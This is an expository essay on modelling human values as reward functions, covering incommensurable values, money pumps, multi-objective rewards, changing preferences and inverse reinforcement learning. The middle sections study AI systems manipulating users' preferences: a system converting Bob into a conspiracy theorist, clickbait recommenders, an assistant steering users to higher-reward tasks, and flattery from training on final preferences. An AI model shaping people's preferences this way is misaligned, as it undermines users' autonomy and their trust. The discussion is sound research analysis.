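The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, concludes from this that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, because such a function ranks all states of the world, and no such ranking exists if Berlin is right. Anyone who builds one anyway must weight the values arbitrarily, let the ranking change with context so that it is no longer transitive, or represent only part of what people value while claiming to represent all of it.

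This conclusion doesn't follow, because a utility function doesn't measure a quantity that its options share. The traveller's 0.75 for Bangkok came from comparing gambles, which required no unit common to Bangkok and Cardiff. Wang makes a similar point with fruit. Apples and oranges differ in kind, yet a shopper may be exactly indifferent between getting three apples with four oranges and getting one apple with seven oranges. In Wang's account, incommensurability is a relation between options, not between the objectives behind them. Few people could say whether liberty matters more than equality in general, but most would accept a trivial restriction on liberty to end a gross inequality.

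Spizzirri's conclusion therefore needs another premise, that people cannot rank some pairs of options even when they take everything into account. The small-improvement argument supplies this premise, and a single such pair is enough to rule out a complete representation. But a utility function can still match every comparison the woman makes and be wrong only in ranking the pairs she doesn't. How much that matters depends on how common those pairs are and what is at stake in them, and we can't learn either from Berlin's argument.

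### The case for a complete ranking

People who defend a single scale can point out that the woman will end up in one career or the other. If she takes the law job, she has shown that law was worth more to her, all things considered. Institutions also make choices that weigh one value against another. Wang describes a proposed rule for allocating donated livers that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. The penalty sets how much extra urgency makes up for a longer journey. On their view, somebody has to receive the liver, so every rule contains some rate of exchange, and calling the values incommensurable only hides it. Economists built the theory of revealed preference on this idea. It holds that buyers who choose one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another show that they prefer the one they chose.

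Wang replies that a choice can have several explanations. Someone who picks a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer Lisbon only after thinking through a hard choice. The theory treats all three alike because it assumes completeness, so it can't be evidence for completeness. A single choice also doesn't reveal a rate of exchange. If the team with the honest and kind assistant picks the blunt answer over the gentle one, this shows at most that honesty deserves more than about 55% of the weight. The liver rule's fixed penalty, by contrast, is a rate of exchange that applies to every patient.

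The other argument is that people with gaps in their preferences can lose money. Suppose the woman holds the better-paid law offer, L+. A recruiter offers to exchange it for the music career. She accepts, since neither is better and she has no reason to refuse. The recruiter then offers to exchange music for the law career without the raise, and she accepts for the same reason. She now has the law career she started with, but earns £1,000 a year less. The recruiter can then charge her £500 to get L+ back, which is worth paying, and start again.

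Philosophers call this a money pump. It can't work on someone whose preferences have a utility function. If she values music at least as highly as L+, she values it more highly than L and refuses the second exchange. If she values it less than L+, she refuses the first. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) develops the idea most fully. It argues first for completeness, then uses completeness to derive transitivity, independence and continuity.

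### A rule that prevents the loss

The recruiter's scheme works only if the woman ignores what she has given up. She can protect herself by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down L+ when she exchanged it for music. The law career without the raise is worse than L+, so under this rule she refuses it and keeps the music career. Music isn't worse than what she started with, so she is no worse off, and she never had to rank music against law.

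Elliott Thornley uses this rule in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) to dispute the belief, common in AI alignment, that certain theorems prove a capable agent must maximize expected utility or suffer avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness as an axiom, so it cannot show that an agent must have complete preferences. The claim about losses needs a separate argument, such as the money pump, and an agent that follows the rule cannot be money-pumped. Sami Petersen has since formalized a rule of this kind and shown that it makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps.

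Whether a rational agent may let the past influence its choices remains in dispute. Gustafsson relies on the principle that only the options still ahead should matter, so the woman should answer an offer of the ordinary law job the same way whether or not she once declined a better one. Broome's account of such cases suggests that her earlier choice can matter, because when she chose music over the better-paid law job, she also chose it over every worse law job. She can change her mind, but she would then have to disown her first decision. Her situation would be puzzling only if she endorsed both decisions at once.

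Broome's answer seems more natural for people, who remember what they turned down. A machine needs memory to follow the rule, much as it does to pursue a goal that depends on history. An observer could also misread the resulting choices, because refusing to leave music for law looks just like preferring music. Thornley's argument shows only that an AI system could have gaps in its preferences without ending up worse off because of them. It leaves open whether human values have such gaps.

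### Rewards with more than one number

A partial order is a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. For the woman, L+ ranks above L, but music is unranked relative to both. A designer can build a partial order in several ways, some of which fail the small-improvement test.

The simplest way to represent such values is a vector reward, which keeps a separate score for each value. One answer ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A blunt answer that scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.3 for kindness is therefore unranked against a gentle one that scores 0.4 and 0.9, as it should be if the choice is hard. But this method leaves far too many pairs unranked. An evasive answer that scores 0.1 for honesty and 0.35 for kindness is also unranked against the blunt one, because it is slightly kinder. In Wang's more extreme example, the method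 cannot rank preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake. It also cannot distinguish a hard choice from an exact tie.

Wang suggests using several reward models that weight the values slightly differently, and ranking one option above another only if all the models agree. For example, if a team considers any weight for honesty between 40% and 70% reasonable, each model would use a weight in that range. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each hold a permissible view.

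| Answer | Honesty and kindness | Score with 40% honesty | Score with 70% honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Blunt, slightly kinder | 0.9 and 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Gentle | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Evasive | 0.1 and 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Every weighting in the range ranks the blunt answer above the evasive one, which makes that choice easy. Choosing between the blunt and gentle answers is hard because some weightings rank the blunt one higher and others the gentle one. Making the blunt answer slightly kinder raises its score under every weighting, but different weightings still rank different answers first, as in the example of the two careers and the pay rise.

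Interval utilities are more compact because they keep only the lowest and highest score of each option. The intervals are 0.54 to 0.72 for the blunt answer, 0.57 to 0.74 for its kinder version and 0.55 to 0.70 for the gentle one. They are hard to compare because they don't record which weighting produced which score. If one interval must lie entirely above the other, the kinder version no longer beats the blunt answer. If it is enough for both ends to be higher, the kinder version beats the gentle answer, even though the weightings disagree about those two.

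Keeping the whole set of weightings also helps with a problem about risk and incommensurable options that the philosopher Caspar Hare described in 2010. Suppose a coin toss will decide the woman's career. Under one plan, heads means law and tails means music, each with an extra £1,000. Under the other, heads means music and tails means law, with no extra money. However the coin lands, the result under the first plan is no better than the result under the second. Yet the first plan offers the same chances of the same careers, with £1,000 more in either case, and Hare argues that she should take it. If every utility function in the set assigns value to the extra money, then every one gives the first plan a higher average utility.

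The set's exact boundaries are a weakness, because a team that can't justify a weight of 55% will hardly be able to justify limits of 40% and 70% either. Wang offers the method as a concept, has not tested it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model.

### Experiments with separate rewards for separate values

Researchers have begun to train systems that learn a reward for each value. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first fitted a reward function for each value, using comparisons of how much better one course of action served that value than another. They then inferred from an agent's behaviour how it weighted the values. The agents were simulated, so the researchers knew the true weights.

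In one task, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balanced professionalism (good practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). In the other, drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network, choosing among 714 road segments according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned rewards ordered random pairs of behaviours correctly more than 98% of the time in the firefighter task and every time in the driving task.

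The algorithm inferred the firefighters' weights almost exactly, but it was less accurate for some of the drivers. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, and the algorithm inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It still predicted the driver's routes, because roads that save fuel tend to save time as well, and different weights can produce the same journey. An algorithm can therefore match a person's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about their values.

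Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues extended the approach to groups in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their algorithm learns one shared reward vector, groups agents with similar priorities into clusters, and trains a policy for each cluster. They tested it on 15 simulated firefighters with five sets of weights, and on 28 simulated agents with 14 sets of weights in a driving task that involved safety, comfort and reaching a destination.

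The algorithm predicted 96.8% of the firefighters' overall preferences on comparisons held back from training, against 92.2% for an earlier method. In the driving task, the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%. It usually grouped the firefighters into four clusters and the drivers, who had 14 sets of priorities, into four to six. Fewer than half of the firefighter clusters' weightings produced a policy among the best available trade-offs, although most came close.

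These results show that a system can learn each value's contribution as well as the total. They aren't evidence that it can represent incommensurable values, because both studies gave every simulated agent a fixed weighted sum. In the study of groups, an agent comparing two behaviours could favour the first, favour the second or be indifferent, but could not report that it was unable to rank them. Once the algorithm has a cluster's weights, it multiplies them by the reward vector and trains the policy on the resulting single number.

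### Acting on a hard choice

Spizzirri argues that this always happens in the end. A system can keep a set of undominated options in view while it deliberates, but it has to act on one of them. Spizzirri sees a problem with each of the three ways to choose: applying a weighting returns to the common measure, picking arbitrarily abandons alignment, and asking a person each time doesn't scale.

The verdict on arbitrary picking is too harsh. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as all the others from choosing one that is not worse than any other. By the second standard, choosing either career or either holiday is justified. Wang thinks tossing a coin is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but inappropriate for Sartre's student, who ought to deliberate. An AI system would therefore need to represent both whether a choice is hard and how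 much it matters.

Chang wants AI systems to hand such choices to people. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, she says that ethics, law and economics all rest on the false assumption that one of two values must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. *The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her research project, which aims to redesign how AI systems process decisions that involve values, in areas such as recruitment and criminal justice.

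The reason for involving a person in a hard choice is that a person can commit to an option, not that the person knows the answer. According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang holds that people can respond to a hard choice by committing or by drifting. Someone who commits to a partner puts herself behind the choice, which makes that partner the best one for her. If she drifts into the relationship instead, he remains on a par with the other possible partners. Chang thinks that commitments partly determine what a person values afterwards, and that a machine cannot make them.

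Chang (2025), in the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, describes a hiring system that can report a hard choice as well as a winner or a tie. If two candidates are on a par, one more productive and the other a better colleague, the system refers them to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity, it tells the system, which raises the weight of productivity just enough to put the more productive candidate first and keeps the new weight. If the committee merely drifts towards that candidate without committing, the system records the choice but continues to treat similar pairs as hard. Chang accepts that such a system could never be fully autonomous and would be too slow for some uses.

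Recognizing the hard cases may be the greater obstacle. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) point out that parity, unlike equality, is not transitive. L and an improved version, L+, can both be on a par with music even though L+ is better than L, so a machine can't work out one comparison by chaining others. Wang adds that a model's uncertainty is a poor signal of a hard choice because it is also high when options are tied or information is missing. Language models can describe a choice as hard, but Wang regards this as predicting what people would say. Training them to identify hard choices reliably would require raters who can tell incommensurability from indifference and from doubt. Raters could instead answer two ordinary comparison questions, one before and one after a small improvement to one option. That would expose indifference, though a rater who was merely unsure might give the same answers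 as one facing a hard choice.

The proposal is also hard to apply when decisions must be made quickly. A self-driving car continually chooses a path by adding up weighted costs for safety, comfort and progress, and it would be dangerous to hand control to the driver whenever two paths were on a par. People can still make the hard choice in advance, as in the liver study. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, discarded those that were worse on every count, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers choose a rule, a single formula ranks the patients for each available liver.

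## Values that change, depend on context or rest on reasons

Even if a person could rank every pair of outcomes, the ranking would leave out her reasons, which determine what she will say about new cases. It would also reflect her judgments at only one time and in one role, and she may judge differently next year or at work.

### Two people with the same ranking

Ada and Ben both rate answers for the honest and kind assistant. When a user asks about a business plan that will probably fail, they both prefer the blunt answer to the gentle one. Ada prefers it because she thinks misleading people is disrespectful. Ben doesn't mind a comforting half-truth, but he wants to stop the user from losing her savings. Another user writes that his shop closed last year and asks whether the idea was ever any good. A blunt answer can no longer save him any money, so Ben now prefers the gentle one, while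 Ada still prefers the blunt one. A reward model fitted only to their first comparisons could not predict that they would disagree, because those comparisons were identical.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe "preference" as a thin concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. "Disrespectful" is a thick concept, because someone who calls an answer disrespectful both criticizes it and describes what is wrong with it. Beauty, humour and health are also thick concepts. On this view, people first apply such concepts to their options and then construct their preferences from the results, so a preference is evidence of what someone values, not the value itself.

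The natural reply is that a reward function can include the reasons. Suppose we score each answer 1 or 0 for candour, for savings protected and for hurt caused. The blunt answer about the business plan scores 1 on all three, and the gentle one scores 0 on all three. We can then write

- Ada's reward = 3 × candour − hurt
- Ben's reward = 3 × savings − hurt

Both formulas score the blunt answer at 2 and the gentle answer at 0. For the shop that has already closed, no answer protects any savings. Ada's formula still scores the blunt answer at 2, but Ben's scores it at −1 and so ranks the gentle answer higher.

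The reply is right that numbers can represent either person's reasons, but someone still has to find out which formula describes which person. More comparisons would help if they were the right ones, but Edelman and colleagues argue that choosing them requires a theory of what people value. For example, to learn whether someone has integrity, we might ask about telling the truth when it is unkind or keeping a promise under pressure, but we would know to ask those questions only if we already understood integrity.

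Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that thick concepts such as helpfulness and novelty can serve as simple inputs to a formula. Judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought it closer. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with everything already known in its field. This is a good objection to a reward function built from a short list of measurable features, but a weaker one to a large neural network, which could in principle perform such computations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves think that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words.

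Their other objection is that a formula assigns weights to values without justifying them. Ada's formula counts candour three times as heavily as hurt but includes no reason for doing so. They suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options under each concept separately, then weighs the results against each other as far as the situation allows, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked, and it can record why one consideration outweighed another.

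That record matters most when people disagree. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, one group ranks free speech above content moderation because free speech helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher because harmful speech threatens people's dignity and safety. Either group could offer evidence or arguments that might change the other's mind. The rankings alone give them nothing to discuss and make the dispute look like a difference in taste.

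### Preferences that an AI system can change

A designer who knew a person's preferences and the reasons for them would still have to decide which to serve if the preferences changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual model of reinforcement learning, which has one fixed reward function, to include such changes. It adds a variable θ (theta) for the person's frame of mind, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and θ, and every value of θ has its own reward function, so the same event can have a different score under each one.

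In their main example, an AI system chooses at each step (say, each day) whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, and gives a reward of 10 to a day without them and −100 to a day with them. If the system shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 to a day with them and −100 to a day without. If the system stops, he returns to his original view. Each version of Bob rates every day, including days he would spend as the other version.

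The table compares leaving Bob alone every day with showing him conspiracy theories every day.

| Whose scores count | Two days without | Two days with | Three days without | Three days with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is each day | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

Bob's initial preferences always favour leaving him alone, and his final preferences always favour the conspiracy theories. His current preferences favour leaving him alone if the system plans for two days. If it plans for three, they favour the conspiracy theories, because two days of enthusiasm outweigh one day of disgust.

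Bob's frame of mind can be added to the state, just as the last spelling was added so that a Markov reward could express the goal of consistent spelling. A single reward function can then score each day as the Bob living through it would. As Carroll and colleagues point out, this amounts to choosing the middle row of the table, and that choice turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist within three days. They also prove that an ordinary reward function can express any other standard that scores whole histories, provided the state includes the full history. Using a reward function therefore doesn't settle which Bob matters, because one can be written for any answer.

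Using the middle row's numbers to argue that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that 100 means the same amount to both versions of him. Comparing their numbers also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. The original Bob could get his way over longer periods by changing his −100 to −1,000, the later Bob could respond by raising his 100, and neither would have a reason to stop.

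The scores also don't capture what makes Bob's case disturbing. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same scores, in which a digital personal trainer can nudge Diana off the couch. She doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the nudges to continue. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but any formula that uses only the scores must treat the two alike. Carroll and colleagues accept that the cases could be distinguished with a fuller description, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant from people, especially as rewards.

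### Eight standards for changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging an AI system's behaviour when preferences change. The table below shows what each standard recommends for Bob and for two other people. Derek, an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue that ambition. The third person is a reader who enjoys clickbait at first but later loses trust in the site that recommends it.

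| Standard | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences at each step | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone | Show news, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final preferences | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage him until the last step, then stop | Show news |
| Initial preferences | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Show clickbait |
| Preferences the person would have had without the AI | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Show clickbait |
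| Current preferences, but without altering how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news |
| Current preferences, looking only one step ahead | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Show clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Every version must do at least as well as without the AI | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news |

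The best plan for Derek differs depending on whether it is judged by his initial, current or final preferences. The plan based on his final preferences is the oddest. The assistant stops at the last step so that Derek is ambitious when he looks back and approves of all the years he spent as an unhappy poet.

A system that satisfies a person's initial preferences gains nothing by changing them, but satisfying them can still change the person, as in Derek's case. It can also keep someone from changing. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and learning them again later might not help because he would ask for more of the same.

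Only two standards avoid every recommendation that Carroll and colleagues consider undesirable. One forbids the system from changing how preferences develop, and the other requires every version of the person to do at least as well as they would without the AI. In these three cases, both standards recommend what would have happened anyway, and they would also leave Diana on the couch. The second standard permits influence that no version of the person objects to. In another example, it recommends that the system make a man, Charlie, anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water, and Carroll and colleagues find this recommendation hard to judge.

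Planning over a shorter period is not a reliable fix either. A system that looks only one day ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, but it does have an incentive to show clickbait, which earns reward immediately but reduces trust later. The danger of planning over long periods extends beyond Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after switching. They prove that if the average reward after the switch is high enough, a system that maximizes current preferences will cause the switch if it plans far enough ahead.

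They argue that existing methods adopt some of these standards by default. A recommender system trained on clicks comes closest to using current preferences, because each click reflects the user's frame of mind at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's judgments of finished answers resembles using final preferences, which could help explain why chatbots flatter. Developers who learn a reward model once and then train a system on long simulated conversations rely on initial preferences.

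The paper *static vs dynamic alignment* draws a similar contrast between an AI model that follows what people wanted when it was trained and one that follows what they want now. It concludes that training is more likely to produce the first but that the second would be better. Bob's case is a reason for caution about the second, because the system may have caused what he wants now. A system can do this without lies or obvious pressure. In an example from *on preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, a person and an AI system make dinner together, and the system changes what the person wants just by remarking on how healthy or popular a dish is.

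One common suggestion is to serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when people's preferences change because they learned something. It doesn't help when the change leaves them no better informed, as when they adapt to an oppressive situation or take up a new way of life. More information wouldn't settle Derek's case either, since he wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy.

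### Standards for a role

At any one time, a person can also want different things in different settings. A teacher may want strict fairness in her classroom and special treatment for her own child at home. The reward function could take the setting as a second input, so that the system pursues one goal when it marks her students' essays and another when it plans her child's birthday party.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if the system adds up its rewards across settings, this creates a new incentive to steer users towards the tasks that earn more. Suppose an assistant earns an average reward of 0.9 for recipes and 0.6 for tax returns. It can raise its total by persuading users to ask for recipes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving the system preferences only within a given sequence of tasks. It would try to do each task well but would have no preference between a tax return and a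 recipe, so it would have no reason to steer the user towards either.

Critics have objected that a system able to plan its own later choices could still manipulate users. Suppose the assistant has no preference between helping with taxes and helping with recipes, and by default gets the user to switch to recipes half the time. Nine in ten tax returns are easy, and the assistant prefers these to hard ones. By default, it ends up with a recipe 50% of the time, an easy return 45% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. If it instead gets the user to switch for every hard return and for four in nine of the easy ones, it still gets recipes 50% of the time, but the other 50% are all easy returns. The assistant prefers this outcome, even though it has no preference between recipes and taxes, but the user gets no help with hard returns. Elliott Thornley, whose work on incomplete preferences inspired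 the proposal, acknowledges that such cases are a limitation.

For assistants that work across many settings, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the target. They think an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, as we expect a good doctor to do more than give patients whatever they ask for. A good assistant would admit when it is unsure what the user wants and not pretend that a hard choice has a best answer. It would let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to help harm other people. Such an assistant might help Derek find out what a poet's life is like without pushing him into it.

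The people a system affects would negotiate its standards. Self-driving cars, for example, should follow the rules of the road whatever their passengers prefer. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on principles like these more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes. If negotiations fail, developers could use the standards that people would probably have agreed to, or each group could run its own system, provided that system does little harm to others. For more dangerous systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least agree on minimum safety rules.

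A developer could accept the proposal and keep training a reward model in much the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that companies usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. The raters are already applying standards for a role, and their comparisons are evidence of what those standards require.

That also means the old trade-offs remain. A good assistant is both honest and kind, so the team with the failing business plan still has to choose between the blunt answer and the gentle one. Calling these standards instead of preferences doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other. Some standards avoid this problem because they work as prohibitions. A car can be programmed to stop at red lights without assigning a value to running one. But prohibitions can conflict too, and the negotiators would then have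 to decide which comes first.

### Aspirations instead of actual preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to negotiated standards for a different reason, which is that even a fair procedure may result in endorsing harmful values if the negotiators hold them. They argue that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their revealed preferences, because the two often conflict. For example, people say they want accurate answers but tend to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

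Kazeev and Phan also cite surveys finding that about 30% of adults worldwide believe raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say taking a bribe is never justifiable. Some of their other figures are weaker evidence about values. For example, 68% of Europeans agree that bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but this is a belief about how people get services, and those who hold it may disapprove of the practice.

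Their alternative is a minimum standard with four parts, each of which developers can test without asking whether people approve. Developers can check accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against the system's own estimates of what is true, and lawfulness against the predictable application of rules. Under their proposal, systems that meet this minimum could adapt to local values on questions such as individualism versus collectivism or direct versus indirect speech. The gentle answer about the business plan would fail the honesty test if the assistant had obscured the flaw to win approval. The standard provides no basis for choosing between two frank answers that differ only in warmth.

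Kazeev and Phan recognize that the four parts can conflict, so they rank them. The system should be as competent as it can within the limits of accuracy, honesty and the law, and it can refuse when no answer satisfies all three. It therefore may not lie to help the user, however large the benefit. A single reward function can only approximate a rule like that, because strict priorities violate the continuity axiom.

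Even so, they don't treat honesty as absolute. A sales assistant may write a persuasive pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. In their view, the general standard of integrity should be higher than the surrounding society's but not so high that people stop using the product, and somebody has to decide where to set it. If a law requires the system to omit something, as the European "right to be forgotten" does, the system should omit as little as possible and disclose the omission where the law permits. If a law requires a false statement, no answer meets the standard, and the developer must either obey or leave the market.

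They also justify the minimum standard in two different ways. They describe it as what people aspire to, but when critics call it culturally biased, they defend it by pointing to tests that don't depend on what anyone wants. Such tests can show whether an answer is true, but not that people would rather hear the truth than be comforted, so the claim about what people aspire to still requires evidence about people.

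### Thick models of value

In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues proposed structured "thick models of value" as an alternative to preferences and written text. They object to preferences mainly because preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure, and her choices look the same in both cases. A system that learns from choices can also mistake an addiction for something the person cares about.

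Text can express values directly, but it leaves their interpretation open. Suppose a developer instructs an assistant to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The assistant could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three are helpful in some sense, so the instruction doesn't settle which is right. If the developer adds another instruction for this case, it may interact with the existing ones in unforeseen ways. People who contribute to such texts also tend to offer political slogans, which may reflect their allegiances more than their values.

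A thick model would specify what counts as a value and how values relate, much as a grammar specifies how to form sentences but not what they say. Edelman and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A model could count something as a value only if people consider it part of living well, which would exclude getting rich only as a means to something else. It could require each value to be linked to real situations in which people used it to justify an action. It could also record when one value improves on others. If honesty and tact conflict, for instance, respect for the other person might be a more comprehensive value that explains when each should come first.

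In a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. People who disagree about abortion may still agree about that. A survey of preferences would instead ask which choice ChatGPT should recommend, and a request for written principles might produce "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

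The restrictions are themselves value judgments. Someone has to decide that wealth is only a means, or that respect improves on honesty and tact, and people may disagree about both. The team may also remain undecided between the blunt and gentle answers, since Ada and Ben could each argue that respect supports their side. In comparing the three approaches, Edelman and colleagues list "Still mostly theoretical" and the small number of implementations among the problems of thick models.

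## Inferring a reward when the person is assumed to choose rationally

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what people value from what they do. It assumes that a person's policy is the best one and searches for a reward function that would make it so. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form. IRL is useful when a reward function is hard to write by hand. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note that even putting a peg in a hole, guided by camera images, requires a complicated reward function.

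An IRL algorithm needs a description of the environment: the states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the discount factor. It also needs the person's policy or, more realistically, recordings of what the person did.

Suppose Maya can walk to her office directly or by way of a café, and every morning she goes by the café. Let x be her reward for walking from home to the café, y for going on from the café to the office, and z for walking straight to the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, her choice is optimal if

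x + 0.9y ≥ z.

In larger environments, there is one such inequality for every state and every other action the person could have taken there. Each holds if taking the other action once and then returning to the usual policy would not have given a higher return. Any reward function that satisfies all of these inequalities explains the behaviour.

Many rewards fit Maya's behaviour. She may like the café (x = 1 and the others 0) or dislike the direct road (z = −1 and the others 0). All three rewards could also be 0, because 0 ≥ 0. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, because no alternative gives a higher reward.

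### Picking one reward from many

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour look better than the alternatives by the largest margin. A common version also subtracts a penalty for the size of the rewards, which favours simple explanations. For Maya, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the algorithm would maximize

x + 0.9y − z − λ(|x| + |y| + |z|),

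where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, the answer is that she likes both parts of the café route and dislikes the direct road (1, 1 and −1). With λ = 0.95, she no longer cares about the walk from the café to the office (1, 0 and −1). With λ = 2, the answer is zero everywhere again. Maya did the same thing in all three cases. The rule gives a definite answer, but it has no evidence that her preference is a strong one.

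Maximum-margin methods also have trouble with imperfect behaviour. If a driver sometimes takes a wrong turn, there may be no reward function that makes everything the driver did clearly better than the alternatives.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. If a driver averages 6 miles of motorway and 3 left turns per trip, a system with the same averages earns the same average reward whatever the weights are, so their method doesn't need to find the right weights.

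But many different mixtures of routes have those averages. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the mixture with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over routes as evenly as the averages allow and so adds no preference beyond what they require. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Two routes with the same total are equally likely, and a route whose total is 1 higher is about 2.7 times as likely.

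They tested this on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features of the roads and turns. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the model's most likely route matched the real one for 79% of the distance on average. A maximum-margin method matched 75%, and predicting the fastest route matched 72%. As with the simulated drivers in Shanghai, predicting the routes well doesn't show that the weights are right.

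### Ambiguity that more observation can remove

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates "representational" ambiguity, which comes from how we write rewards down, from "experimental" ambiguity, which comes from watching the person in too few situations.

The unit of reward is representational, like counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same amount to every reward also leaves the goal unchanged if the interaction never ends, because every policy then collects the same bonus. In a world with four states, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore describe the same goal as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also treat a reward of zero in every state as representational. No experiment can rule it out, because it fits any behaviour in any environment, so they set it aside and ask only whether an algorithm can identify the reward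 of someone who prefers some outcomes to others.

Their example of experimental ambiguity is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. One of the shortest paths passes through another square, y. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent heads for y once x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y must be rewarding. With a discount factor of 0.8, seven extra steps shrink a reward to 21% of its value, so y must be worth at least about a fifth as much as x.

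An experimenter who could freely rearrange the environment would need very few experiments. The agent first chooses between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and the experimenter keeps the winners until only the best state is left, then finds the worst in the same way. Gambles between the best and the worst then place each remaining state on a scale, as they did for the traveller's Bangkok. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this would take about 21 experiments. By contrast, Amin and Singh simulated learning from a single maze of 100 squares in which the highest reward was 10. Even in the best of many attempts, the largest error in any square's reward averaged more than 5.

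Nobody has that much control over a person's surroundings, as Amin and Singh acknowledge. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a more natural setting, in which an AI system acts for someone in one task after another. Whenever the system's choice surprises the person, they demonstrate what it should have done. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low.

Some parts of a reward function can't be inferred however many people we watch. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for environments with variables that nobody's actions affect. For example, we can't learn how much Maya enjoys sunshine by watching her, because she can't choose the weather. A system acting for her can't choose it either, so it may not need this information.

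### Potential shaping

Another change to the rewards is just as harmless as a change of units but much harder to spot. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for any state where the interaction ends. Then change the reward for each step from a state s to a state s' as follows:

R' = R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

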